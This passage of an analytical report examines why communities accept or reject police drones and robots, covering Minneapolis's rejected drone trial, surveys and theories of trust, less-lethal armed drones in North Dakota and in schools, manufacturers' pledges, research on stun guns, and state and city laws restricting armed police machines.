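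Distrust of the police cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the same distrusted department in Minneapolis was already flying drones and no council vote stopped it. It owned 29 drones, which had flown more than 640 missions since 2022, and in June 2026 police used drones to locate an armed man during an eight-hour standoff. Officers launched the existing drones from their cars after colleagues at the scene asked for one, whereas the new drones would have gone first, to ordinary calls, across one part of the city. Residents may also have known little about the existing drones.

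Attendance at a hearing is also a poor measure of public opinion, since people who dislike a proposal are more likely to attend. A minority of the written comments supported the drones, citing illegal dumping, chop shops and police who arrive too late. Council Member Jamison Whiting received substantial feedback on both sides, according to his *7.16.26 Scorecard* (2026). The people who would have lived under the drones were also divided, and both council members from the north side, Vetaw and Pearll Warren, voted for the trial.

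Whiting's vote shows that someone can distrust the police and still want drones. He had worked on police reform as a city attorney, and he accepted nearly all the objections, including those about over-policing and data. He would have voted against a long contract. But he argued that the surest way to reduce killings by police is to have fewer tense encounters between officers and residents. If a drone shows that reported gunshots are teenagers with fireworks, no officer arrives with a gun drawn. He noted that in St. Paul 11 percent of calls with a drone did not need an officer, which is less than half the share in Chula Vista.

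In Gallup's national polling from the summer of 2020, only 19 percent of Black adults had high confidence in the police, compared with 56 percent of white adults. But 81 percent of Black adults wanted police to spend at least as much time in their neighborhood as they already did. Someone with both views could reasonably support or oppose a drone trial.

### What older surveys found about drones

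Most of the research on public attitudes to police drones dates from the mid-2010s, before cities began sending drones to 911 calls. Merola and Murphy (2022), in *Understanding the Public's Opinions of UAV-Assisted Residential Monitoring by Police*, noted that earlier studies of particular surveillance uses relied on data from 2015 or before. These results therefore describe past attitudes, but they still help distinguish the two explanations.

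In June 2014, Miethe, Lieberman and colleagues asked 636 American adults from three commercial online panels whether they supported using drones for nine purposes (*Public Attitudes about Aerial Drone Activities*).

| Use of drones | Support |
|---|---|
| Search and rescue in remote areas | 93% |
| Climate and geological mapping | 87% |
| Military operations | 73% |
| Traffic monitoring | 71% |
| Border patrol | 68% |
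| News reporting | 56% |
| Detecting crime in public places | 48% |
| Monitoring crowds at large events | 43% |
| Delivering small parcels to homes | 42% |

The respondents were not a random sample of the country, and the three panels differed in age, education and income. But the panels ranked the uses in much the same order, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.97, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

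Support for drones varied by 51 points across the uses in the table, which a general fear of drones can't easily explain. More people supported military drones than drones looking for street-level drug dealing. Distrust of the police doesn't fully explain the ranking either, because parcel delivery came last. Support may depend more on how close the drone comes to the respondent's own life. People were most willing to accept drones over wilderness and least willing to accept them over crowds or at front doors. Similarly, 72 percent were very concerned about drones monitoring people around their homes, compared with 26 percent for public places such as parks and streets.

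This could help explain Minneapolis. Most people can expect a drone sent to a standoff to fly over someone else's house, but one that answers ordinary 911 calls could fly over their own. This is a guess, because the 2014 survey did not ask about anything like the Minneapolis trial.

Among people who wanted government to put public safety ahead of individual rights, 69 percent supported using drones to detect crime in public places, compared with 34 percent of those with the opposite priority. Support was 63 percent among people over 50 and 35 percent among those under 30.

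The same research group then studied policing in particular. *Big Hover or Big Brother?* (Sakiyama, Miethe and colleagues, 2016) reported a national survey in which support again depended on what police would do with the drones. Trust in the police cannot explain that by itself, because each respondent has the same opinion of the police when answering every question. It could still raise or lower all of a person's answers. *The Thin Blue Line meets the Big Blue Sky* (Heen, Lieberman and Miethe, 2017) tested this possibility with a national survey of how well people's views of police legitimacy and effectiveness predicted their support for police drones. Such a survey can show that the two attitudes go together, but not that trust causes the support, since a person's politics may shape both.

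### How people imagine security robots

Interviews show more of the reasoning behind such answers. For *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (2023), Marcu, Lin and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States in the summer and fall of 2020. They showed participants photographs of an airport, a shopping mall, a grocery store, a playground and a residential street, each edited to include a Knightscope K5, a wheeled patrol robot about five feet tall. None had knowingly encountered a security robot before.

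When asked what these robots could do, people mentioned cameras, facial recognition, tasers and guns, and some referred to *RoboCop*. People who see an unarmed robot don't know what it carries, so they may object to it as if it were armed.

One of participants' main worries was not knowing whether a robot made its own decisions or someone was steering it. They feared malfunctions if the robot was in control, and the person's motives if someone was steering it. Who controlled the robot mattered to these participants at least as much as the robot itself. One would not trust either ICE or the local police with security robots, and mentioned a man who had died in police custody in the same city. Others trusted public agencies more than companies, because a company answers to its customers.

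But some women said they would feel safer with a robot than with a male guard in a dark parking lot, because a robot would have no bad intentions.

Marcu and colleagues wanted to hear from communities that police robots affect, but they recruited online, and none of their 17 participants was Black. The interviews also took place during the protests over George Floyd's murder, which probably made participants think more about race and policing. The study is good evidence of the kinds of reasons people give, but it can't show how common each reason is, least of all among the residents who have most often objected to police robots.

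### Procedural justice

The psychologist Tom Tyler developed the best-known theory of why people trust or distrust police. His book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) drew on interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, about half of whom he interviewed again a year later. People obeyed the law more because they thought the authorities were legitimate than because they feared punishment. Whether they saw the authorities as legitimate depended heavily on how fairly police and judges had treated them, even when the outcome went against them.

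In Tyler's theory of procedural justice, people look for a chance to tell their side, decisions that follow consistent rules, respect, and signs that the authority cares about their interests. Sunshine and Tyler (2003) found that New Yorkers who thought the police were legitimate were also more willing to give them power and discretion. Police who ask for a new machine are asking for more power, so the theory predicts that people who think police have treated them unfairly will resist it, however good the machine is.

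Much of the evidence that fair treatment builds trust in the police is correlational, and people who already like the police may remember their encounters as fairer. In a randomized trial in Queensland, Australia, officers at roadside breath tests followed a script that explained the stop and invited drivers' views, and drivers left with a better opinion of the police. A similar trial in Scotland found no such benefit, and drivers' satisfaction fell. The association between fair treatment and trust is well established, but police may not be able to create trust quickly by changing how officers talk.

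Still, procedural justice explains things that fear of machines does not. Sara Olson, who protested in St. Paul, complained that "we weren't asked if we wanted it". Another opponent, Wyatt Miller, wanted a public debate so that residents could decide whether they wanted the program. Both complaints are about residents' say in the decision, not what a drone does in the air. The theory also explains why opposition continued despite good results. If people mainly judged the drones by their usefulness, a rescued child should have won some of them over. One resident at the meeting accepted that police saw the drones as a way to help people but still opposed them.

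The theory may also explain why a machine makes distrust worse. People can't explain themselves to a drone overhead, or argue with it, as they could with an officer, and its operator may be miles away. But if the drone saves an officer a trip, nobody has to be stopped or questioned. Whiting relied on this point in arguing for the trial, though the theory alone does not show whether residents would feel better treated.

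Other parts of the record fit the theory badly. Minneapolis gave opponents much of what the theory recommends, including a public hearing, a public log of flights, written limits and a second vote before any lasting contract, but opposition remained intense. Defenders of procedural justice can plausibly reply that one good process doesn't make up for decades of bad ones, but that makes the theory harder to test. New York's police succeeded in bringing back the robot dog in 2023 with less public say than Minneapolis allowed. St. Louis also got further than Minneapolis. Lippmann (2026), in *St. Louis police first responder drones expected to fly by Friday*, reported in November that the city's police board was expected to approve rules for such drones. The governor appoints most of that board, so its members have less to fear from angry residents than a city council does.

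Who makes the decision may therefore matter more to the outcome than how many people feel ignored. In Minneapolis, Council Member Jamal Osman supported the trial until he learned that ICE and the Israeli military used Skydio's drones. If he had kept supporting it, the proposal would have passed seven to five. He said he was still open to drones from a company that did not supply militaries "killing other people". Because he objected to the seller, the same council might let the same police fly a similar drone from another manufacturer.

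## Are machines with less-lethal weapons treated differently?

Machines that carry pepper spray, tear gas or a stun gun fall between the unarmed drones that Minneapolis refused and the lethal robots that San Francisco banned. American lawmakers have been fairly willing to allow them. North Dakota's legislature left them legal in 2015, and Florida and Georgia are now paying to put them in schools. But American police have hardly used them, so the best evidence about their effects comes from the stun guns that officers carry.

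### North Dakota's drone law

In 2015 Rick Becker, a Republican state representative in North Dakota, introduced a bill to make police get a warrant before watching people with drones and to ban all weapons on police drones. His first attempt had failed two years earlier. This time a House committee asked the police to suggest wording they could accept. The police spent two weeks on a draft that became most of the law, their lobbyist recalled in the North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2017 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2017). The final text banned only "lethal weapons". New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) reported that Becker accepted the change because he wanted the warrant rule to pass.

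Police wanted the change so that tactical teams could send pepper spray or similar munitions in to a barricaded suspect, but they were unsure what the law allowed. According to KAXE's *North Dakota law aims to set parameters for police use of drones* (2015), Michael Reitan, president of the state's police association, read it as allowing only weapons he considered nonlethal, such as pepper spray, and still banning rubber bullets and beanbag rounds because they can kill.

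North Dakota tightened its rules on arming police drones, though by less than Becker wanted. Headlines saying it had legalized armed police drones were misleading, because only seven states restricted weapons on drones at all, and state drone laws in the other 43 already left police free to add a stun gun.

North Dakota's police showed little interest in arming their drones. The only agency in the state with clearance to fly them in 2015 was the Grand Forks County sheriff's department, whose policy barred weapons. Sheriff Bob Rost said of arming drones, "we wouldn't even think of it." Becker replied that departments can change their policies, so the state needed a law.

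He tried again in 2017, arguing that a weapon on a drone takes away an officer's "humanity" and any real knowledge of what is going on, according to Prairie Public's *House rejects further limits on weaponizing drones* (2017). The police lobbyist said he knew of no drones that could deliver tear gas, and one legislator dismissed the bill as a reaction to the press. The House rejected it 56 to 36, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1167* (2017).

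The debate had become more concrete by the time Becker returned in 2019. Israeli forces had dropped tear gas from drones on crowds in Gaza in 2018, and Indian police would later do the same to protesting farmers. The North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2019 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2019) record one member suggesting that a drone with tear gas or smoke could be a good deterrent for crowds. Becker said this was exactly his worry. The committee's chairman objected that the bill targeted a technology when it should target misconduct, whatever tool an officer used. The committee voted eight to six against the bill, and the law did not change.

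The North Dakota Legislative Assembly finally addressed less-lethal weapons in *House Bill No. 1613* (2025), which passed 91–0 and 46–0. Police may now use a less-lethal weapon on a drone or robot only if a person controls it remotely and it cannot fire autonomously. They must first adopt a written policy naming who can authorize force. Lethal weapons on drones remain illegal. The act defines a less-lethal weapon as one that creates no substantial risk of serious injury or death "when used by an individual with proper training". Even with that training, a weapon may not be as safe when used from the air, because the operator sees the target only through a camera.

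Ten years after the 2015 law, nobody seems to have used the permission. In the North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025), officers described using drones to photograph crashes, search houses, find missing people and survey a train derailment. They opposed an early draft of a bill that would have stopped them from using drones in hostage negotiations, and none of them asked to arm one. North Dakota shows that legislators will tolerate less-lethal drones in law, but not how residents would react to being sprayed by one.

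### Axon's stun-gun drone

Axon, the Arizona company that makes the Taser, wanted to put one on a drone. In the spring of 2022, its ethics advisory board of outside experts considered a small trial in which police would use the drone only where it might spare them from firing a gun. The board voted eight to four against the trial. Members expected that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a trial would need.

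On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, while police waited more than an hour to enter the classroom. On June 2, Axon announced that it was developing stun-gun drones, linked to live camera feeds, to place in schools and other likely targets. A trained person would decide whether to fire. The plan was much larger than the one the board had rejected, and board members had pleaded with the company not to announce it.

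Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned over its plan to put stun drones in schools, accusing the company of exploiting recent mass shootings. One was Barry Friedman, a co-author of *Regulating Police Robots*. Axon paused the project within days of announcing it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) reports that the board feared the drones would stun innocent students or be hacked.

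Axon does not seem to have publicly resumed the project. Accounts from the summer of 2026 still describe it as halted or paused, with no sign of a drone on sale. The company can end its pause at any time, because no law or contract required it to stop.

The board's formal advice failed to stop Axon from announcing the drone. The experts, whom Axon had chosen, then stopped the project by resigning publicly when the company's reputation was vulnerable. No council or legislature ever voted on the drone, so this was not a case of the public refusing a machine.

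### Campus Guardian Angel

Another company has since taken a similar idea into schools. Mithril Defense, a startup in Austin, Texas, sells a system called Campus Guardian Angel. Its founder, Justin Marston, has said that Uvalde and the cheap attack drones of the war in Ukraine gave him the idea.

Each school keeps drones about the size of a pizza in armored boxes in its hallways. When a teacher presses a panic button or uses an app, a pilot in Austin launches the drones and flies them to the attacker using their cameras and a map of the building. The company aims for the drones to arrive within 15 seconds. They flash strobes, sound sirens, spray pepper gel and ram the attacker at up to 60 miles an hour. Blad (2026) reports in *Drones to Stop School Shootings* that they carry lances for breaking windows but cannot get through a closed door until somebody opens it.

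These machines are remote-controlled, because a person decides on each use of force, but that person is not a police officer. In May 2026, Mithril's response team had five pilots, all recruited from competitive drone racing, and also included former dispatchers and tactical officers. The chief pilot told KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, that the company hires only "the best pilots". That is some reassurance that they will hit the right person, but skill at flying is different from judgment about when to hurt someone. Courts and legislatures wrote most of the rules on police force with officers in mind, and it is unclear how those rules would apply to a contractor's employee in another state.

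| Place | Schools | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Three, starting with Deltona High School | The state, $557,000, with another $564,000 for the next school year |
| Georgia | Five, not yet chosen in July 2026 | The state, about $500,000 |
| Colorado | One charter school | The school itself |

Deltona High, near Orlando, has about 1,700 students and planned to have 39 drones. Other schools can lease the system for about 50 cents per square foot a year, so a 200,000-square-foot building would cost about $100,000 a year. Florida has added money for three more districts, according to WTXL, a Tallahassee television station. In May 2026 a U.S. House committee urged the Justice Department to let schools spend some federal safety grants on American-made, non-lethal drones.

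There are no results yet from a real attack. In the company's demonstrations, the drones face a mannequin. At Deltona in May, three drones with flashing lights circled the mannequin until an officer tackled it, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs active shooter* (2026). How the drones would perform in a real attack was still an open question when Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026) covered the Deltona system in October.

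Florida plans to review violent incidents and response times at the schools and to ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. This can't show whether the drones stop shooters, because school shootings are too rare. Education Week counted 13 with injuries or deaths nationwide by late May 2026, and the country has roughly 100,000 public schools. At that rate, one shooting would occur across the nine trial schools every few hundred years. The trial could show how often teachers raise false alarms and how the drone pilots in Austin respond to them, which may matter more to students' safety.

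Critics doubt that the drones would work as advertised. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that gunmen move quickly and that several teachers often press their buttons at once, so pilots would struggle to locate the attacker. Curtis Lavarello, another consultant, feared that a pilot would hit a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the gunman. The company and its critics disagree about whether an attacker firing at a drone would help. "If you're shooting at the drone, we love that," co-founder Bill King told KTNV, since bullets aimed at a drone are not aimed at a child. EFF asked what would happen to people fleeing behind the drone. In a crowded hallway, the danger to those people seems at least as realistic as the benefit King hopes for.

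### What a company's promise is worth

Skydio, whose drones the Minneapolis council turned down in July 2026, published a set of principles in 2020 that included "We will not put weapons on our drones". The company also promised to oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. On a podcast in June 2026, its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had "gotten some things wrong" by leading people to think it would prevent the military from arming its drones. He called it misguided for a technology company to write such policies.

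U.S. soldiers had already dropped live grenades from a Skydio drone in a test in Germany, and Bry said objections inside the company had not stopped such experiments. DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) notes that the no-weapons promise was still on Skydio's website when he spoke.

Bry argued that a company's restrictions mostly weaken the responsible buyers who obey them, since terrorists and hostile armies ignore them. He also thought that soldiers who answer to elected leaders should decide what weapons to use. The second argument has some force, and by the same reasoning a city council should decide whether its police may arm drones. But then the council cannot rely on Skydio's old promise instead of making its own rule.

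EFF overstated Bry's position when it took his words to mean that Skydio will not restrict what any customer does with its drones. He was answering a question about the military, and he did not withdraw the promise on autonomous weapons. EFF is more convincing on the broader point that, where no law covers the subject, manufacturers largely decide whether police drones carry weapons by choosing what to sell. Skydio changed its position without a vote or any formal notice to the cities that use its drones.

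The October 2022 pledge by Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers has some of the same weaknesses. The companies promised to review customers' plans only "when possible", and they said they did not object to technology that governments already use to defend themselves and uphold their laws.

Unitree, a Chinese company, signed the pledge. In 2024, Chinese state television showed soldiers on exercise with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's. The company said it did not sell to the military. If that is true, someone else armed the robot after the sale, and the pledge gave Unitree no way to prevent it. Boston Dynamics goes further by forbidding harmful use in its terms of sale, which a court could enforce. But only the company can decide to sue, and if a police department broke the terms, the company would have to sue its own customer.

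The promises have some effect. Boston Dynamics would find it embarrassing to sell an armed Spot after its pledge, and a police department that wanted one would have to find another supplier. The promises work best as a delay while legislators decide. Some states have already written bans that also cover less-lethal weapons.

### Does easier force mean more force?

Supporters of less-lethal machines expect them to replace guns. An officer facing an armed man may shoot because waiting could be fatal, but a remote pilot can spray him and try again if the spray misses. If the pilot has made a mistake, the person sprayed will probably survive. On this view, a pepper-spray drone at Uvalde might have reached the gunman while officers stood in the hallway.

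Opponents expect police to use the machines mostly where they would not have fired a gun. Sending a drone takes little effort and puts the user in no danger, and because the weapon seldom kills, the decision feels less serious. Police might then spray someone they would otherwise have talked to or waited out. Marston has already described a fairly wide range of uses for his school drones. He said they would not be used to break up a schoolyard fight, but could be if a student pulled a knife.

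Police departments bought stun guns on a similar promise, that officers could stop dangerous people without shooting them, and researchers have studied the effects.

The economists Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger (2018) studied Chicago's police department, which gave stun guns to many more patrol officers in 2010. Officers used stun guns much more, but at first other kinds of force hardly fell, so total use of force rose. After retraining, officers substituted stun guns for other force more often. Fewer officers got hurt, but civilians' injuries did not fall, and Ba and Grogger found no evidence that police fired their guns less.

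A randomized trial in the City of London, the capital's financial district, had a similar result on the amount of force. Barak Ariel and colleagues (2019) compared frontline officers' shifts with and without stun guns. Officers used force 48 percent more often on the stun-gun shifts and were assaulted about twice as often, even though they fired the weapons only twice all year. The researchers suspected that the sight of a weapon made people more aggressive. But British officers rarely carry guns, so the trial could not show whether stun guns replace firearms.

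Other evidence favors the weapons. John MacDonald and colleagues (2009) analyzed more than 24,000 uses of force by twelve American police departments and found that suspects were much less likely to be injured when officers used a stun gun or pepper spray. Their data covered only incidents in which an officer used force, so they can't show whether the weapons led officers to use force more often. Stun guns may well reduce injuries in a given struggle and still lead officers to use force more often.

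The evidence is mixed on whether making force easier to use leads to more of it. It gives fairly poor support to the claim that less-lethal weapons replace guns, which failed a direct test in Chicago.

Applying these findings to drones takes some guesswork. Officers carry stun guns all day and have constant opportunities to use them, but a school drone stays in its box unless someone raises an alarm. The danger that Chicago's experience suggests is greater for police drones that fly to ordinary 911 calls, because adding pepper spray would bring a weapon to thousands of encounters where nobody had considered using force.

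### The image of an armed attacker

School drones have met less opposition than most of the machines in the earlier disputes, partly because people picture them being used against a school shooter. Hardly anyone worries about pepper-spraying someone who is already killing children, when talking or waiting would lead to more deaths. The critics quoted above mostly fear for bystanders.

When the North Dakota committee debated the same weapons, police talked about barricaded suspects, while several legislators thought of the protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline near the Standing Rock reservation in 2016 and 2017, where police had used tear gas and rubber bullets. Representative Ruth Buffalo asked her colleagues to distinguish an armed standoff from people exercising their right to protest. The 2015 law made no such distinction, and an authorization justified by the threat of a gunman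 would also have let police use the weapons on a crowd. A system installed in a school is easier to limit to gunmen, because it stays in one building and its operators answer only alarms from there.

The school setting cannot explain everything, since Axon also proposed armed drones to stop school shootings, nine days after Uvalde, when sympathy should have been greatest. Axon's weapon was different, and pepper gel may sound milder than an electric shock. Axon also had a board whose members could embarrass it by resigning, and Mithril did not. San Francisco's police had also cited a mass shooting, but for a policy that covered many other situations.

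Parents have still objected. "These are our tender babies," one told ABC11 (*Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters*, 2026), complaining that the pilots would be in Texas. Jaclyn Corin, who survived the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, would rather officials spent the money on preventing gun violence. At Deltona, the deputy assigned to the school welcomed the drones as a way to find an attacker faster.

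Nobody has published a poll showing which view is more common, and the votes in state legislatures are weak evidence. Georgia's money was part of the state budget. Matt Dubnik, who chairs the state House's education budget subcommittee, said hundreds of legislators agreed with him when they passed it, but a legislator could vote for a whole budget without caring about one small item. One mother near Atlanta learned from the television news that the state had approached her child's school. She wasn't sure the drones would work but was willing to try them, because she had "put $100,000 toward worse things."

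## What limits have American states and cities written into law?

Most American states have never decided whether police may arm a robot or a drone. Guariglia wrote in November 2026 that lawmakers and residents across the country were realizing that no laws protect them from armed police machines. Virginia and Maine are exceptions, as their legislatures banned armed police drones more than a decade ago.

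States do regulate drones in general. According to Stateside's *How 2026 Became a Turning Point for Drone Policy* (2026), 23 states enacted drone laws in the first half of 2026. Most of these laws were about stopping dangerous drones, restricting where drones fly, or security in government purchases.

### Laws in force

The table sorts some of the main limits by what they forbid, from the broadest to the narrowest.

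| What it forbids | Place and date | Machines | Weapons | Who must obey | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any armed drone | Wisconsin, 2014 | Drones | Any that make a drone "weaponized" | Everyone | The military |
| Armed police drones | Virginia, 2013 | Drones | Any that make a drone "weaponized" | State and local agencies | Wallops Island; drones that disable other drones |
| Armed police drones | Maine, 2015 | Drones | Any that make a drone "weaponized" | State and local police | None |
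| Lethal use | North Dakota, 2015 and 2025 | Drones; robots too since 2025 | Lethal weapons on drones; less-lethal weapons that fire autonomously | Police | Remote-controlled less-lethal weapons, under a written policy |
| Lethal use | San Francisco, 2022 | Robots | Any used as deadly force | City police | None |
| Autonomous lethal use | Atlanta, 2026 (as introduced) | AI tools and autonomous weapons | Lethal | City police | Tools under human oversight |

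The Code of Virginia bars state and local agencies from deploying weaponized drones except at the space and naval facilities on Wallops Island. The Maine Legislature's *Regulation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* is stricter and provides that police may "in no case" use a weaponized drone or help anyone else use one.

Both bans cover only aircraft. The Dallas robot rolled along a hallway, so police in Portland, Maine, could kill a gunman with a similar robot without breaking their state's drone law. Both legislatures acted before the Dallas killing, when drones were the machines in the news.

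Maine also bars police departments from acquiring any drone, armed or not, without the approval of the elected body that oversees them. The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns to limit federal power, praised this rule because it lets residents keep police drones out altogether. Portland's council used the rule in November 2025 to refuse one drone costing about $45,000, by four votes to three. The council approved the purchase the following March, six to three, on condition that police not use the drone to watch people exercising their rights to speech and assembly (USI, 2026).

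### Bills that failed or stalled

Legislators have proposed much wider limits than they have enacted.

| What it would forbid | Bill | Machines and weapons | Who would have to obey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any armed robot | California AB 2681, 2024 | Robotic devices with a weapon | Everyone, including police | Passed, then vetoed |
| Any armed robot | Montana bill | Robots with guns, swords or other weapons | Everyone, including police | Not passed |
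| Armed police robots | New York City Int. 2240-A, 2021 | Robots with any weapon, or used in a way likely to kill or seriously injure | City police | Not passed |
| Armed or surveillance police robots | New York S 3049, 2025 | Robots that have weapons, may cause injury or carry out surveillance | Police | In committee, January 2026 |
| Civilian armed robots | New York's Responsible Robotics Act | Robots and drones with guns, stun guns, chemical agents, lasers or explosives | Civilians, with exemptions for police and defense contractors | Not passed |
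| Civilian armed robots | Massachusetts H 5444, 2026 | Robotic devices with guns, explosives or chemical agents | Everyone, with exceptions for police | Passed the House |

Bills that ban armed drones but exempt police are common, and they usually follow a frightening video of something a civilian built. In Connecticut, a teenager posted footage of one drone carrying a flamethrower and another carrying a gun, and legislators responded with a ban that exempted law enforcement (McNabb, 2017, *The Problem With Banning "Weaponized" Drones*). The exemption worried civil liberties advocates, and the ban itself worried the drone industry. The Tenth Amendment Center objected to similar exemptions in Tennessee and South Carolina bills, arguing that a legislature that bans armed drones for everyone except police has tacitly approved them for police.

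That argument is more plausible politically than legally. In a state with no statute on armed drones, state law already doesn't stop police from arming one, and an exemption doesn't change that. But an exemption can make a later ban harder to pass, because a department could point out that legislators had considered restricting police and chosen not to.

New York's proposed Responsible Robotics Act would fine violators $25,000 to $100,000 and require police to disclose when they deploy an armed robot, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, called it an "important step" but wanted more done about surveillance by robots. State senator Jabari Brisport's bill would ban police from using robots for surveillance, as well as armed robots and unarmed robots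 that might injure someone, according to LegiList's *S 3049* (2025). A Rhode Island bill would have gone further and stopped police from acquiring any robot dogs or drones.

### California's veto

AB 2681, a California bill by Assembly member Akilah Weber, would have made it an offense to manufacture, modify, sell, transfer or operate a robotic device carrying a weapon, with no exception for police. It passed both chambers of the legislature with no votes against it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

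Newsom wrote that he supported sensible restrictions but wanted police to keep the option of using robots for force. He gave the example of an armed, barricaded suspect, against whom police sometimes use a remote-controlled robot "to deploy less-lethal force" to drive him out or protect officers. POLICE Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024) observed that this repeated the police lobby's argument almost word for word.

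Newsom's example describes a real practice with a plausible benefit, but it justifies only an exception for less-lethal weapons under remote control, like the one North Dakota adopted a few months later. It does not justify lethal police robots, yet his veto of the whole bill left California without a statewide ban on them. Each city and county still sets its own policy under AB 481, the state's equipment law.

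California's legislature had far more than the two-thirds needed to override the governor's veto, but it has not overridden one in more than forty years.

Bloomberg Government's *Killer Robots Targeted in Statehouses From Boston to Sacramento* (2024) reports that robot manufacturers championed the California and Massachusetts bans as part of a public relations fight against people who post popular videos of homemade armed robots. A company that sells four-legged robots to warehouses has good reason to fear that a customer will attach a flamethrower to one. A ban also binds competitors that never signed the industry's pledge against weaponizing robots. Manufacturers have less reason to support limits on police departments, which buy their robots.

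### Massachusetts and the police exception

Massachusetts legislators have filed a version of their robot bill in every session since 2017. The House passed one, H 5444, in 2026 by 155 votes to 1. The only dissenter, Republican John Gaskey, did not explain his vote on the floor.

The bill would ban making, selling, possessing or operating an armed robotic device, and using a robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain someone. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reports that offenders would face a mandatory sentence of 18 months to five years in prison. The military, the National Guard and some defense contractors would be exempt, and the attorney general could grant waivers for research, education or entertainment. Representative Michael Day, who introduced the bill on the floor, cited two cases involving civilians, a Tennessee man caught preparing to attack an electrical substation with a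 drone bomb and an Arizona teenager who had planned to explode a drone at a Pride parade.

Police could still use armed robots to dispose of bombs or to respond to imminent threats. They would need a warrant to send a robot anywhere an officer would need one to enter. The ACLU of Massachusetts, which backed the original version of the bill, said the warrant rule had an exception for "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies that leave no time to ask a judge.

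The warrant rule would protect homes from robot searches but do little to limit force. A warrant to enter an apartment does not determine what an officer may do to the person inside, and a siege with an armed man would often count as an emergency anyway. The limit on force would come from the phrase about imminent threats. San Francisco's police used nearly the same condition in the 2022 policy that their city rejected. A Massachusetts department could therefore argue that the bill permits a robot to kill a cornered gunman.

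New York's exception is narrower. According to Popular Science, it allows officials to use an armed robot for "destruction of property" when they perceive an imminent threat to human life. Under that wording, police could use a robot to blow open a door, but they would struggle to justify using the explosive against the person behind it.

The Massachusetts bill would also let people harmed by a violation sue and require police agencies to report periodically on their use of robots, according to *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* by Mintz, a law firm that advises technology companies. Boston Dynamics and two industry groups testified for the Senate version of the bill in July 2025.

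H 5444 was before the Senate's Ways and Means Committee when the legislature entered the last weeks of its formal session. There is no sign that the Senate passed it before the session ended on July 31, so it does not seem to have become law. Legislators can still pass bills in informal sessions for the rest of the year, but a single member's objection can then block one.

### Atlanta's H.A.L.T. Act

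In late September 2026, U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "Autonomous Warfare Command" to speed up the military's use of drones, robots and AI. Atlanta council member Liliana Bakhtiari introduced the H.A.L.T. Act soon after, expecting the technology to reach cities next. Atlanta's police had no such weapons and had not asked for any.

The Atlanta City Council acted on the measure at a heated meeting on October 19, two weeks after Bakhtiari introduced it (Ritchie, 2026, *Atlanta City Council halts ‘robots with guns,’ endorses Starbucks boycott*).

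The act's scope depends on its exact wording, which news reports described differently before the vote. Abusaid (2026) wrote in *'Robots with guns'* that the measure would stop police from acquiring AI tools that can use lethal force without human oversight. Under this version, a robot with a rifle and a human operator would be legal. WSB-TV described a ban on buying or accepting "weaponized AI systems" as well as autonomous weapons, which could cover a machine that only stuns people.

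Bakhtiari seems to have had the wider version in mind. An Axon executive had talked earlier in the year about future drones that fire Tasers, and Bakhtiari told WSB-TV that the act would ban them. But under Axon's 2022 plan, a trained person would decide on every shot, and a Taser is a less-lethal weapon. If the final text kept both the word "lethal" and the phrase about human oversight, a court could easily conclude that it allows such drones.

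"Human oversight" is also a looser standard than a human approval requirement. Someone who watches several drones on a screen and can stop any of them is overseeing them, even if the drones fire on their own. A human approval requirement would prohibit this.

### How the wording decides what a ban does

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which has campaigned against armed police machines since 2021, wants a law that covers both drones and robots, bars every kind of bodily harm, and stops cities from buying armed machines. It considers San Francisco's ban too weak because the ban stops only deadly force.

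The gap in Virginia's and Maine's laws is a strong reason to name both robots and drones. A legislature worried that its law will become outdated could define the machine by what it does. North Dakota came close to this in 2025 by applying its rules on remote control to both drones and robots.

"Weapon" is harder to define. Virginia's code uses the word "weaponized" without naming particular weapons. The state's 2015 bill, as first filed, referred to any "lethal or nonlethal weapon", according to LegiScan's *VA SB1301* (2015), but legislators dropped those words. A police lawyer could argue that they meant to leave pepper spray legal, and an opponent could answer that "weaponized" already covered it, but nobody has needed a court to settle the question.

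Charlottesville, Virginia, had already used broader wording in a 2013 resolution, reproduced in Swanson's *Local and State Resolutions*. It opposed drones carrying any projectile, chemical, electrical or other device "designed to harm, incapacitate, or otherwise negatively impact a human being". This covers pepper spray, stun guns and tear gas, and perhaps a loud siren. It would not cover a drone that rams people, as the school drones now being tested in Florida do, because the harm comes from the aircraft itself. EFF's proposal does cover such "kinetic strikes".

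New York City's 2021 bill dealt with the problem in fifteen lines by combining two tests. Under the text quoted in Wood's *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*, police could not use, try to use or threaten to use a robot "armed with any weapon", nor use any robot in a way substantially likely to cause death or serious injury. The first test covers a robot armed with pepper spray, and the second covers a bomb-disposal robot that officers turn into a bomb. The ban on threats matters because police could use an armed robot to force someone to surrender without firing it. Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) urged governments elsewhere to copy the bill.

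A definition can also be too broad. A ban on all projectiles would outlaw the PAN disruptor, which protects bomb technicians. Most bills therefore make an exception for explosives disposal, and the exception is harmless if it applies only to objects. An exception for emergencies is much riskier. Police have asked for lethal robots only for emergencies, so a ban with a general emergency exception would permit the use that started the debate, though it would still rule out armed robots on routine patrol.

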